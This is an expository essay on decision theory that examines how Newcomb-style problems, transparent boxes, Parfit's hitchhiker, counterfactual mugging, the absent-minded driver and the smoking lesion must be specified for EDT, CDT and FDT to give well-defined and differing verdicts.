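In this version of FDT, the agent weighs each possible link between her reasoning and the forecast by how likely she thinks it is. Let r be her credence that the forecast came from a perfect copy of her, and suppose that otherwise it had nothing to do with her reasoning. One-boxing gains r × $1,000,000 in expectation and costs $1,000, so she takes one box when r is above 0.1%. The expected values change smoothly as r rises, and her sudden switch from two boxes to one is no stranger than the switch in Thoma's boat example. This approach handles agents who are unsure how the predictor works, but it doesn't help an agent who knows exactly how it works and can't say whether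 such a crude model counts as running her procedure. The threshold is also so low that even a slight suspicion that the predictor runs a copy is enough for an FDT agent to take one box, so a vague description of the predictor isn't neutral between the two choices.

*Pragmatic FDT* suggests that an agent could investigate a predictor's record with randomised trials. For example, an experimenter could choose players at random and give them a private reason to take both boxes. The nationality predictor would mispredict many of the Scots in this group. A predictor that modelled each player, including what the experimenter had told her, should be about as accurate as before.

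### Players who toss a coin

In a footnote, Nozick added that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the player to randomise her choice, for example by tossing a coin. Without a rule like this, the player's options can conflict with the predictor's accuracy. If she tosses a fair coin whose result nobody can foresee, any forecast has only a 50% chance of being right, so 99% accuracy is impossible.

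In *Cheating Omega*, a player plans to beat the predictor by choosing with a phone app that works like a quantum coin toss. Her gain depends on the predictor's rule. If it fills the closed box whenever one-boxing is the more likely choice, a player who takes one box with a probability of 51% is sure of the million and has a 49% chance of an extra $1,000, for an expected total of $1,000,490. Under Nozick's rule, the closed box would be empty and she would expect only $490.

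*How to formalize predictors* distinguishes three things the predictor could learn about a player who tosses a coin:

- the odds, such as "50% one box, 50% two"
- a sample choice, drawn at random with the same odds as hers
- the choice she will actually make, including how the coin will land

If the predictor learns the player's odds of taking only one box, the author still has to say what it does with them. Suppose it fills the box unless the player is certain to take both. The player then wants the smallest chance above zero of taking only one box. No such chance exists, so no plan is best, and the problem fails Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists.

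The other two possibilities avoid the problem. If the player takes one box with probability x, the closed box is full with probability x in both cases, and her expected winnings are x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000, which is highest at x = 1. But the two cases give a player who tosses a fair coin different chances of winning $1,001,000. Her chance is one in four if the predictor draws a sample, and zero if it knows how the coin will land.

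### One game or two?

David Wolpert of NASA and the physicist Gregory Benford see a different gap in the description. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), later published in a journal as *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013), they argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering questions about different games. Benford had published papers with Newcomb, who told him he would take only the closed box because there was no point in fighting "a God-like being".

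Let y be the player's choice and g the predictor's forecast. The probability of each combination, P(y, g), can be split in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations are true of any pair of variables, but Wolpert and Benford use them to describe who controls what. In the first game, the predictor sets P(g | y), which is how reliably its forecasts match the choices, and the player sets P(y). If the predictor is perfect, the player does best by making sure she takes one box. Wolpert and Benford call this player Fearful.

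The player in the second game is called Realist. The predictor sets P(g), and the player sets P(y | g). Since she can't see the forecast, she has to use the same probabilities whatever the forecast is, so her choice is statistically independent of it. The dominance argument then applies, and she should take both boxes.

Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, and the player takes one box in 500 of 1,000 games. The predictor forecasts one box in 495 of those 500 games and in five of the others. So she takes one box in 99% of the games where it forecasts one, and in 1% of the games where it forecasts two. Her choice is therefore correlated with the forecast, whereas Realist assumed the two were independent. More generally, if the accuracy is α for both choices, independence requires α² = (1 − α)², which is true only when α is 1/2.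 The exception is a player who is certain to make one particular choice, because a choice that never varies can't be correlated with the forecast.

Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's perfection a red herring because the conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%. They conclude that the problem is "not properly posed" until someone specifies which game it is, and that it then has a single correct answer.

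Their result explains why EDT also takes both boxes when the predictor always forecasts two boxes. In Realist's game, the forecast has the same probability whatever the player chooses, so a + b is exactly 1, which is below the 1.001 that EDT needs for one-boxing.

But a causal decision theorist doesn't have to be Realist. She can accept that the forecast matches her choice 99% of the time and still take both boxes, because CDT recommends this as long as her choice doesn't influence the forecast. The man choosing a career also faced correlation without influence. Wolpert and Benford consider causality controversial and see not needing it as an advantage. Their model therefore can't describe the position most two-boxers hold.

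The clearest example is their argument that nothing changes if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice, even by watching the player. CDT's recommendation, however, depends on how the predictor does this. If it watches the player choose and then fills the box, her choice causes the contents, and CDT recommends taking one box. If it runs a model of her after she has chosen, using only data from before the choice, the forecast is still not an effect of her choice, as *Pragmatic FDT* points out, and CDT recommends taking two. The author therefore has to say what the forecast depends on, as well as when the predictor makes it.

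In other causal structures, neither the choice nor the forecast influences the other. In the golf-swing comparison, for example, the player's psychology influences both. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of FDT, represents the agent as one of several correlated computations. Wolpert and Benford are right that a player can't be both predictable and independent of the forecast. But their argument doesn't show that one-boxers and two-boxers have been discussing different games, because both can accept the 99% correlation and disagree about whether it is a reason to take one box.

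### Can anyone state the problem?

In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) make the stronger claim that nobody can describe the player's circumstances in finitely many words. They start with someone who sees the two boxes and has no beliefs about a predictor. She should obviously take both. To make the problem interesting, whoever poses it has to add that she believes a predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.

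Maitzen and Wilson then ask in which circumstances she will take that many. These can't be the circumstances of someone who has never heard of the predictor, because then the forecast would obviously be "two boxes", and taking both would be her best choice. The forecast must therefore be about how many boxes she will take when she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take. But this longer phrase also ends with "how many boxes she will take", so the same question arises again, without end.

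One reply is to drop the predictor and state how likely the million is, given each choice. Maitzen and Wilson answer that such a conditional probability is defined as a ratio, and the ratio is undefined when the choice has probability zero. They argue that a rational player is certain to take both boxes unless she accepts the claim that one-boxers usually get the million. But she can accept that claim only if her probability of taking one box is above zero, which in turn requires her to accept the claim.

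This is circular, but the author can still give a consistent description. The player can consistently be certain that she will take both boxes, which leaves the figure for one-boxing undefined. She can also consistently give one-boxing some chance and accept that one-boxers usually win, and the author can stipulate that she does. Alternatively, he can treat conditional credences as basic rather than as ratios and state them directly.

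Some philosophers object to giving the player any credence in her own options. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options she is deciding between, and credits Wolfgang Spohn with a similar view. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives restrictions of this kind from a principle against circular reasoning about choices, modeled on the principles logicians use to avoid paradoxes. If Levi is right, EDT can't get its conditional credences from the ratio formula, so an author has to supply them directly. CDT would also have no verdict in the variant with the $2,000 fine, because its answer there depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to take one box.

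The main objection to Maitzen and Wilson's regress is that a description can refer to itself and still be finite. A referee for their paper pointed out that game theory has similarly circular definitions, since a player is rational if she chooses the best response to another player who is also rational. Maitzen and Wilson reply that this doesn't explain what "rational" means. That is a fair criticism of a definition of rationality, but game theorists usually define an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If two drivers both keep left, each is doing the best thing given what the other does, and checking this takes two steps.

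Two equations can define x and y in terms of each other and still have a solution. If x = 10 − y and y = x − 2, someone who keeps replacing each letter with its definition will never finish, but x = 6 and y = 4 satisfy both equations. Similarly, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor requires the forecast to match the choice. Taking one box when the predictor forecast one box meets this requirement, and so does taking two boxes when it forecast two.

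Computer programs are an even more direct example, because a program can contain a complete description of itself. The following English instruction does the same thing: *Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. *Pragmatic FDT* cites 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. For instance, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and refuse otherwise. Similarly, an author could give a predictor the agent's program and the full text of the problem, including the fact that the predictor has them.

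An agent given a finite description may still be unable to finish her reasoning. If she works out the forecast by simulating the predictor, and the predictor works out her choice by simulating her, neither calculation ends. Yudkowsky discusses a similar regress in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, where two players each want to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. He ends the regress there by having each player expect the other to reason the same way and reach the same conclusion, but he has no general method for players whose situations differ. In Newcomb's problem, the author avoids the regress by telling the agent how the predictor responds to each choice, so she doesn't need to simulate it.

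Some self-referring stories do contradict themselves. Suppose someone offers a player a choice between $10 and nothing, and adds a $100 bonus if she chooses irrationally. Taking nothing looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But the bonus would make it the rational choice, so it would earn no bonus, which would make it irrational again. Unlike Newcomb's problem, this story has no consistent payoff for taking nothing. A predictor can cause the same problem if it shows its forecast to a player who has resolved to do the opposite.

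## What the agent sees and remembers before choosing

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, so the player sees before she chooses whether the large box contains the million. The predictor is never wrong, and it puts the million in the large box if and only if it predicts that she will take only that box.

A player could be disposed to take both boxes if she sees the million, and only the large box if she sees that it is empty. If the predictor forecasts that she will take one box, it fills the large box, and she takes both. If it forecasts that she will take both, it leaves the large box empty, and she takes only that one. Either forecast is wrong, so a problem that includes both this player and a predictor that is never wrong is contradictory.

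Other players cause no such trouble. Someone who takes one box whatever she sees makes only the forecast "one" correct, and one who always takes both makes only "two" correct. But a player who takes one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty makes either forecast correct. She could leave with $1,000,000 or with $1,000, and nothing in the story determines which. Hadamard's pairs of equations had one solution, none or infinitely many, depending on the details. Here the number of correct forecasts depends on the player. In the original problem she can't see into the closed box, so she can't make her choice depend on what is in it.

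### Repairing the story

Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the transparent version to Gary Drescher, define the forecast differently. Their predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that the player would take only that box *on seeing that both boxes are full*. This condition is well defined for every player, whatever she ends up seeing. The player who does the opposite of the forecast would take both boxes if she saw them full, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The predictor made no mistake, because it forecast only what she would do if both boxes were full.

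An author could equally base the prediction on what the player would do if she saw that the large box was empty. The table shows each player's winnings under all three definitions, assuming a perfect predictor.

| What the player would do | Forecast of her actual choice | Forecast of her choice on seeing the million | Forecast of her choice on seeing an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box in either case | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
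| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | Impossible | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Both in either case | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The player who made the original story impossible wins the least under one repair and the most under the other, so which plan pays best depends on a few words about what the predictor forecasts.

A more general repair makes the predictor respond to the player's whole *policy*, a plan for what to do given each thing she might observe. Each of the first four cells in the rows above describes a policy. The author states what the predictor does for each one. For example, it might fill the large box only for players who would take one box in either case. The story is then always consistent, because the contents depend on the policy, which doesn't depend on the contents. This repair also makes the payoffs depend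 partly on what the player would do in situations that never arise.

Allowing the predictor to make errors only partly solves the problem of the contrary player. If it forecasts actual choices and is right about 99% of players, she can be among the other 1%. But it is wrong about her every time, so the author can't also say that it is 99% accurate for each player. Errors do solve another problem, which arises with a perfect predictor and Drescher's definition. Anyone who sees the million will then take only the large box. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out that only one choice is consistent with what she knows, which makes the decision trivial. EDT can't compare the options either, because the credence in taking both boxes is zero. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, one in every hundred committed two-boxers sees the million, so it makes sense to ask what a player who sees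 it should do. Yudkowsky and Soares use both repairs together.

### Choosing an act or a policy

A player who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, although EDT recommends taking only one when the contents are hidden. Once she has seen the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, just as the Scottish player's choice gave her no evidence once she knew her nationality.

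FDT recommends one box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent doesn't revise her credences when she sees something. She uses the observation to pick out which output of her procedure she is now settling, and she values each possible output with the credences she had before looking. Let q be her credence that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. With a 99% accurate predictor:

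V(one box if full) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

V(both if full) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

If q is 1, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. The FDT agent therefore takes the million and leaves the $1,000, even though she can see both. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this looks strange and that most people consider taking both boxes rational here.

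One calculation gives the value of an act given what the player has seen, and the other gives the value of a policy for someone who has seen nothing yet. An author has to say whether the player is choosing an act or a policy, and "before she looks" isn't precise enough, because the predictor may or may not have finished by then. Suppose she can bind herself to a policy at one of three times.

| When she settles what to do on seeing the million | EDT | CDT | FDT |
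|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | One box | One box | One box |
| After the forecast but before looking | One box | Both | One box |
| After looking | Both | Both | One box |

Before the forecast, the agent's policy influences the prediction, so even CDT recommends committing to one box. After the forecast but before she looks inside the boxes, her policy is only evidence of their contents, so EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two. Once she has looked, her policy gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT also recommends two boxes, while FDT still recommends one. A problem meant to separate EDT from CDT should therefore have her choose after the forecast but before she looks, and one meant to separate FDT from both should have her choose after she looks.

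Yudkowsky and Soares observe that looking changes EDT's advice so much that an EDT agent would pay not to look. If the predictor forecasts what she will do while blindfolded, wearing the blindfold is worth $990,000 to her and looking is worth $11,000.

The distinction also matters within FDT. The formula above varies the agent's response to one observation and holds her other responses fixed. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares whole policies, although the difference doesn't affect the problems in their paper. The difference matters when the predictor fills the large box only for players who would take one box whether they saw it full or empty. If a player expects to take both boxes when the large one is empty, changing only her response to a full box gains her nothing, since the box will be empty anyway. If she compares whole policies, she finds that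 taking one box in either case is worth about a million.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a story that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will. If left to die, she would lose the equivalent of $1,000,000.

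| | Driver takes her | Driver leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Once she is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so EDT and CDT both refuse. If the driver's 99% applies to payers and refusers alike, the two policies have these values in the desert:

V(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

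V(refuse) = 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Paying is the better policy by $979,010, the same as the difference between FDT's two figures for the transparent boxes when q is 1. Adding $1,001,000 to every number in the hitchhiker's table keeps the ranking the same and gives the payoffs of a player who takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the two problems equivalent and ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes.

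They suggest that the framing may be responsible, since Newcomb's problem emphasizes the money left in the box, while the hitchhiker's story emphasizes dying in the desert. They also suggest that the reason may be that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. If so, the author has left the value of keeping one's word out of the payoffs. An agent who would give more than $1,000 to keep her word loses less by paying than by refusing, so she should also pay according to EDT and CDT. To test the procedures, the author has to stipulate that she cares only about her money and her survival.

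The author also has to rule out contracts. A CDT agent in the desert would sign an enforceable promise to pay, because signing it would cause the driver to rescue her. If the story allows this, she reaches the city under all three procedures, and the case no longer distinguishes them.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent who would get nothing for paying, unlike the hitchhiker, who has already had her ride. A predictor she knows to be honest tells her that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had never heard of this game before, so she could not have committed to paying in advance, and she will never meet the predictor again.

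| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| She would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 |

To someone who doesn't know how the coin landed, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows it landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. EDT and CDT agents therefore refuse. An FDT agent pays if she still evaluates her outputs using the credences she had before the toss.

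One commenter on Nesov's essay argued for paying the $100 because, before the result is known, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the time comes. Another replied that the coin has already landed and the game won't be repeated, so paying can't raise the chance of getting $10,000. The first commenter is right about the expected value of paying as calculated before the toss, and the second is right about its value once the result is known.

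Unlike the act calculation, the policy calculation requires credences from some earlier moment. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two 0.5s come from. The agent hears about the game and the result in the same conversation, so she never knew the stakes while still unsure how the coin had landed. If she values her policy using a credence h in heads, paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive whenever h is above 1/101, or just under 1%. Her credence now is zero. An author who says that she chooses "in advance" therefore has to specify what she knows at that point.

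The agent also has to consider situations she isn't in. A commenter invented a second character, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Nesov's predictor. Suppose that, before meeting either, the agent has credence p that she will meet No-mega and 1 − p that she will meet the predictor. The policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Other commenters objected that an agent facing the predictor knows she hasn't met No-mega. That is a good reason to ignore No-mega if she is choosing an act, but if she is choosing a policy, she has to count every situation she might have met in which her policy would have made a difference. The problem description is then incomplete until the author says what those situations are and how likely they were, or that there were no others.

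Small changes to the story can make paying seem much more reasonable. According to LessWrong, the forum where Nesov published it, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if such predictors were a regular part of life. But if the agent expects more offers, paying today might earn her money later, and then CDT could recommend it too. Another commenter replaced the predictor with a neighbour, Bob, who spends $100 to buy the agent one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Paying him seems only decent. But others pointed out that Bob is a friend whose favours are worth encouraging, and that the story doesn't specify that he would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Without that condition, the agent's willingness to pay has no effect on what she would have won.

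### The absent-minded driver

In the problems so far, the agents forget nothing, and their plans conflict with their acts because someone else responds to the plan. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) produced a similar conflict without a predictor by making the agent forgetful.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get there, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to sleep at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

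If he must choose a definite action, he can't get home, because whatever he does at one intersection he will do at the other. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. So he wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn. He may then reflect that he would have reasoned the same way at an earlier intersection and left the highway there. If so, he concludes that this must be the first intersection and that he should continue.

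Letting him choose at random improves the plan without removing the conflict. Suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Tossing a coin at each intersection would be worth 1.25.

A driver who follows the best plan always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second on two thirds of his trips. Over many trips, then, 3/5 of his arrivals are at the first, and Piccione and Rubinstein take this as his credence that he is there now. Suppose he reconsiders p, assuming that the new value will apply here and at any intersection still to come. If he is at the first, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected value is:

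3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3. So he wants to exit twice as often as he had planned. But if he drove that way on every trip, he would average only 1, while the original plan would have given him 4/3.

### The reply from Aumann, Hart and Perry

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other intersection fixed at the planned 2/3 and ask only whether to exit now.

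Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first intersection, he reaches the second, where he continues with probability 2/3 and exits with probability 1/3, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note, states that in general a decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the stage of action.

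Wei Dai, in an essay also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, notes that in other problems several choices can pass this test when only one of them is the best plan. If the driver can't randomise, no choice passes it. A driver who always continues would do better to exit now, for the reason he found at the start. One who always exits knows he is at the first intersection, and would do better to continue once and exit at the next. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each intersection and follow it, which requires no credence about where he is. Dai guesses that Aumann and colleagues felt such a credence ought to play some part.

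It plays a large part in their reply. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the intersections on it. For the best plan, this makes the driver's credence in the first intersection 2/3 instead of 3/5. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to depart from the plan even if he would still follow it at the other intersection. They don't claim to know which rule is right, but they show that this one can lose money. Suppose a fair coin sends a driver down a road with one intersection or a road with two, all of them identical, and he never exits. By this rule he has a credence of 1/2 that he is on the short road, so he accepts a bet that pays him $1.10 if he is and costs him $1 if he isn't. If someone offers the bet at every intersection, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

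### What the driver's story left open

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answered their critics with a list of questions that the standard way of describing such problems doesn't settle:

- whether the driver can decide when to decide
- whether he makes a plan in advance or decides only on the road
- whether he can change his plan on the way, and change it again later
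- whether he can use a random device

In the models under discussion, which contain no predictors, an agent with perfect recall can ignore these questions because a plan that is best at the outset stays best as he carries it out. The hitchhiker does face a predictor, so her plan doesn't stay best even though her memory is perfect. For the absent-minded driver, different answers to these questions give different probabilities of continuing.

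| What the driver takes himself to be choosing | Probability of continuing | Average payoff if he always drives this way |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| What to do here, with the other intersection fixed at 2/3 | 2/3 (he is indifferent) | 1.33 |
| A new rule from here on, with his credence fixed at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| A rule from here on that he won't want to revise on the road | 4/9 | 1.19 |
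| One rule for both intersections, with his credence changing to match it | about 0.53 | 1.28 |

The last row comes from a commenter on Dai's essay, who also explained what is wrong with it. If the driver continues with probability p, his credence that he is at the first intersection should be 1/(1 + p), which makes his expected value on the road (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). The numerator is twice the value of the plan and is highest at p = 2/3. The denominator is the average number of intersections he reaches per trip. Dividing by it gives his average prospects per intersection, which counts a trip that passes two intersections twice, although it pays him once. That average is the right figure for a bet offered separately at each intersection, but it isn't what he earns by driving.

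The later *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the driver's valuation of his plan changes on the road without giving him a serious reason to abandon it. Piccione and Rubinstein were less sure. They agreed that a driver who can commit himself in the bar should commit to the best plan, and that holding his action at the other intersection fixed is a reasonable assumption, but not that it is the only one. Aumann and colleagues had said that the driver would need a mysterious psychic process to control what he does at the other intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what "mysterious psychic process" convinces him that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later, in circumstances he can't tell apart from these.

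They also described a case in which he really does control both. At each intersection, a computer program chooses for him, continuing with probability 2/3, but first prompts him to confirm it. If he declines, a new program with a different fixed probability replaces it for the rest of the trip, without prompting him again. Suppose the replacement continues with probability 1/3, and he believes that he would have confirmed the old program at any earlier intersection. His credence that he is at the first intersection is then 3/5, declining is worth 1.8 and confirming is worth 1.6, so he should decline. But a driver who always declines sees the prompt only at the first intersection, so he knows where he is when he sees it. There the old program is better, with a value of 4/3 against 1 for the replacement. The author therefore has to specify what the driver believes he did at the previous prompt,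 if there was one.

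## Building a case on which two procedures disagree

A well-posed problem is no help in comparing two procedures if both recommend the same option. An author who wants them to disagree can usually arrange it in four steps:

1. Find a quantity that one procedure uses and the other ignores.
2. Make it vary with the agent's choice.
3. Set the payoffs so that it decides the verdict.
4. Hold everything else fixed.

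EDT and CDT disagree about correlations that don't come from the agent's influence. Suppose an agent can take a bonus worth B or forgo it. She also hopes for some good state of the world, worth G to her, which her choice doesn't affect. Let g be the probability of the good state given that she forgoes the bonus, minus its probability given that she takes it. Then:

V(forgo) − V(take) = g × G − B

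U(forgo) − U(take) = −B

CDT recommends taking the bonus whatever g is, while EDT recommends forgoing it whenever g × G is greater than B. In Newcomb's problem, the prize G is $1,000,000, the bonus B is $1,000, and g is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With those amounts, g only has to exceed 0.001 for the two theories to disagree, as Jeffrey observes in *Decision*. An author who wants a weaker correlation can raise the prize.

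Authors most often get the fourth step wrong. The bonus has to be the same in both states. It wasn't in the variant with the $2,000 fine, so the payoffs and the accuracy figure didn't determine what CDT recommends. The options also mustn't differ in any other way that matters to the agent, as paying and refusing do for a hitchhiker who values keeping her word.

To separate FDT from CDT, an author has to make g come from something that runs or models the agent's reasoning, while separating FDT from EDT requires a different source, such as a gene. Newcomb's problem separates FDT from CDT but not from EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think EDT is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it, because other theories, including FDT, give the same verdict there.

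### The cycle of theories and counterexamples

The online essay *Splitting Decision Theories* describes how these cases usually arise. Someone creates a decision theory, and then someone thinks of a story in which an agent who follows it fails by her own standards, for instance by losing all her money to a blackmailer. The next theory handles that problem, and people look for a story in which the new theory fails.

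To cover all such stories at once, the essay defines split(DT₁, DT₂) as the set of problems on which two theories choose differently. There is a definite set of this kind if the theories really are different and are precise enough to count as mathematical objects. Nobody can yet describe it in general, because theorists have no common notation for stories about boxes, genes and blackmailers. But in the small family of problems with one bonus and one good state, EDT and CDT disagree when g × G is greater than B.

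The essay also suggests ranking theories by how well their agents do on the problems in the set. A commenter objected that this requires a standard of failure, and that stating one comes close to stating a decision theory. Causal decision theorists think two-boxing is right, so they don't count a two-boxer's small winnings as a failure. The four steps have the same limit, because they produce a disagreement without showing which side has made a mistake.

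The philosopher Arif Ahmed started one round of this cycle with a pair of bets. In one, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. She can raise her arm or not. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, given the actual laws, guarantees that she doesn't raise it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
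| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, P must be false and she loses $1. If she doesn't, P must be true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends keeping it down. But she can't influence yesterday or the laws, and raising her arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends raising it. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with g equal to 1, a good state worth $11 and a bonus of $9.

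In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down. He notes that defenders of CDT could reach this verdict by changing how they interpret "if I were to raise my arm". The usual reading holds the past fixed and allows a tiny breach of the laws. The revised reading holds the laws fixed and allows a slightly different past, so P would be false if she raised her arm, and CDT would agree with EDT. Kment then changes the bet to one on the claim that the laws, whatever they are, lead from yesterday's actual state to her not raising her arm. Because the revised reading holds the laws fixed, the truth of this claim doesn't vary with her act, and CDT again recommends raising the arm for an extra $9.

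Kment's own theory is a weighted average of EDT and CDT. The weights depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that facts beyond her influence already determine what she will do. He says that the theory, as it stands, may not handle other counterexamples to CDT.

### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer risk without adding to it. Smoking does cause cancer, but decision theorists used the structure of Fisher's hypothesis to build a case against EDT. In the usual version, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and an agent who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

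The lesion case seems to satisfy all four steps. Given her evidence, she is more likely to have the lesion if she smokes. EDT uses that correlation, which CDT ignores. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, reports that almost everyone thinks the advice to abstain is wrong. An invented population of 200 people shows where the construction can fail.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
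|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with an urge to smoke | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 100 people without the urge | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Everyone | 90 | 65 (72%) | 110 | 25 (23%) |

Suppose smoking adds 10 to the agent's utility and the lesion, which in this version always leads to cancer, subtracts 100. If she knows only the bottom row, the expected utility of smoking is 10 − 72 = −62 and that of abstaining is −23, so according to EDT she should abstain. According to CDT she should smoke, because smoking adds 10 whether or not she has the lesion.

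But she probably knows whether she has an urge to smoke. If she does, her credence that she has the lesion is 80% whatever she decides. Smoking is then worth −70 and abstaining −80, so EDT recommends smoking too. If she has no urge, her credence is 10% whatever she decides, and EDT again recommends smoking. The overall figures for smokers and abstainers differ only because 80 of the 90 smokers have the urge and just 20 of the 110 abstainers do. Once she takes the urge into account, g is zero and the two procedures no longer disagree.

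This is the "tickle" defence, which Huttegger credits to Jeffrey and Eells. As Schwarz sets it out, the defence starts from the idea that the gene most plausibly makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, which they can usually tell they have. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* withdraws its writer's earlier use of the case as an objection to EDT. In that writer's version, the lesion works by making people enjoy smoking.

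People don't always know their own desires, which is one objection to the defence. But this is awkward to stipulate in a test of EDT, because the agent needs to know her utilities to calculate an expected value. If she can't tell how much she wants to smoke, she can't put 10 in the calculation.

Another objection is that the lesion might influence smoking in some way the agent can't feel. An author can amend the case to include such an influence. Suppose that among the 100 people with the urge, 72 of the 80 smokers and 8 of the 20 abstainers have the lesion. Smoking now predicts the lesion even for someone who knows about her urge, since her credence that she has it is 90% if she smokes and 40% if she abstains. Smoking is worth −80 and abstaining −40, so EDT recommends abstaining and the procedures disagree again.

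Under this amendment, the lesion has to affect which people give in to the same urge, perhaps by disturbing how they reason. The figures then describe people who reason in many different ways, and an agent who carefully applies EDT or CDT may doubt that the figures apply to her, so the author has to stipulate that she thinks they do. Evidentialists who want EDT to recommend both smoking and taking one box in Newcomb's problem also have to explain why noticing her own inclinations removes the correlation between the agent's choice and the lesion but not the correlation between her choice and the prediction.

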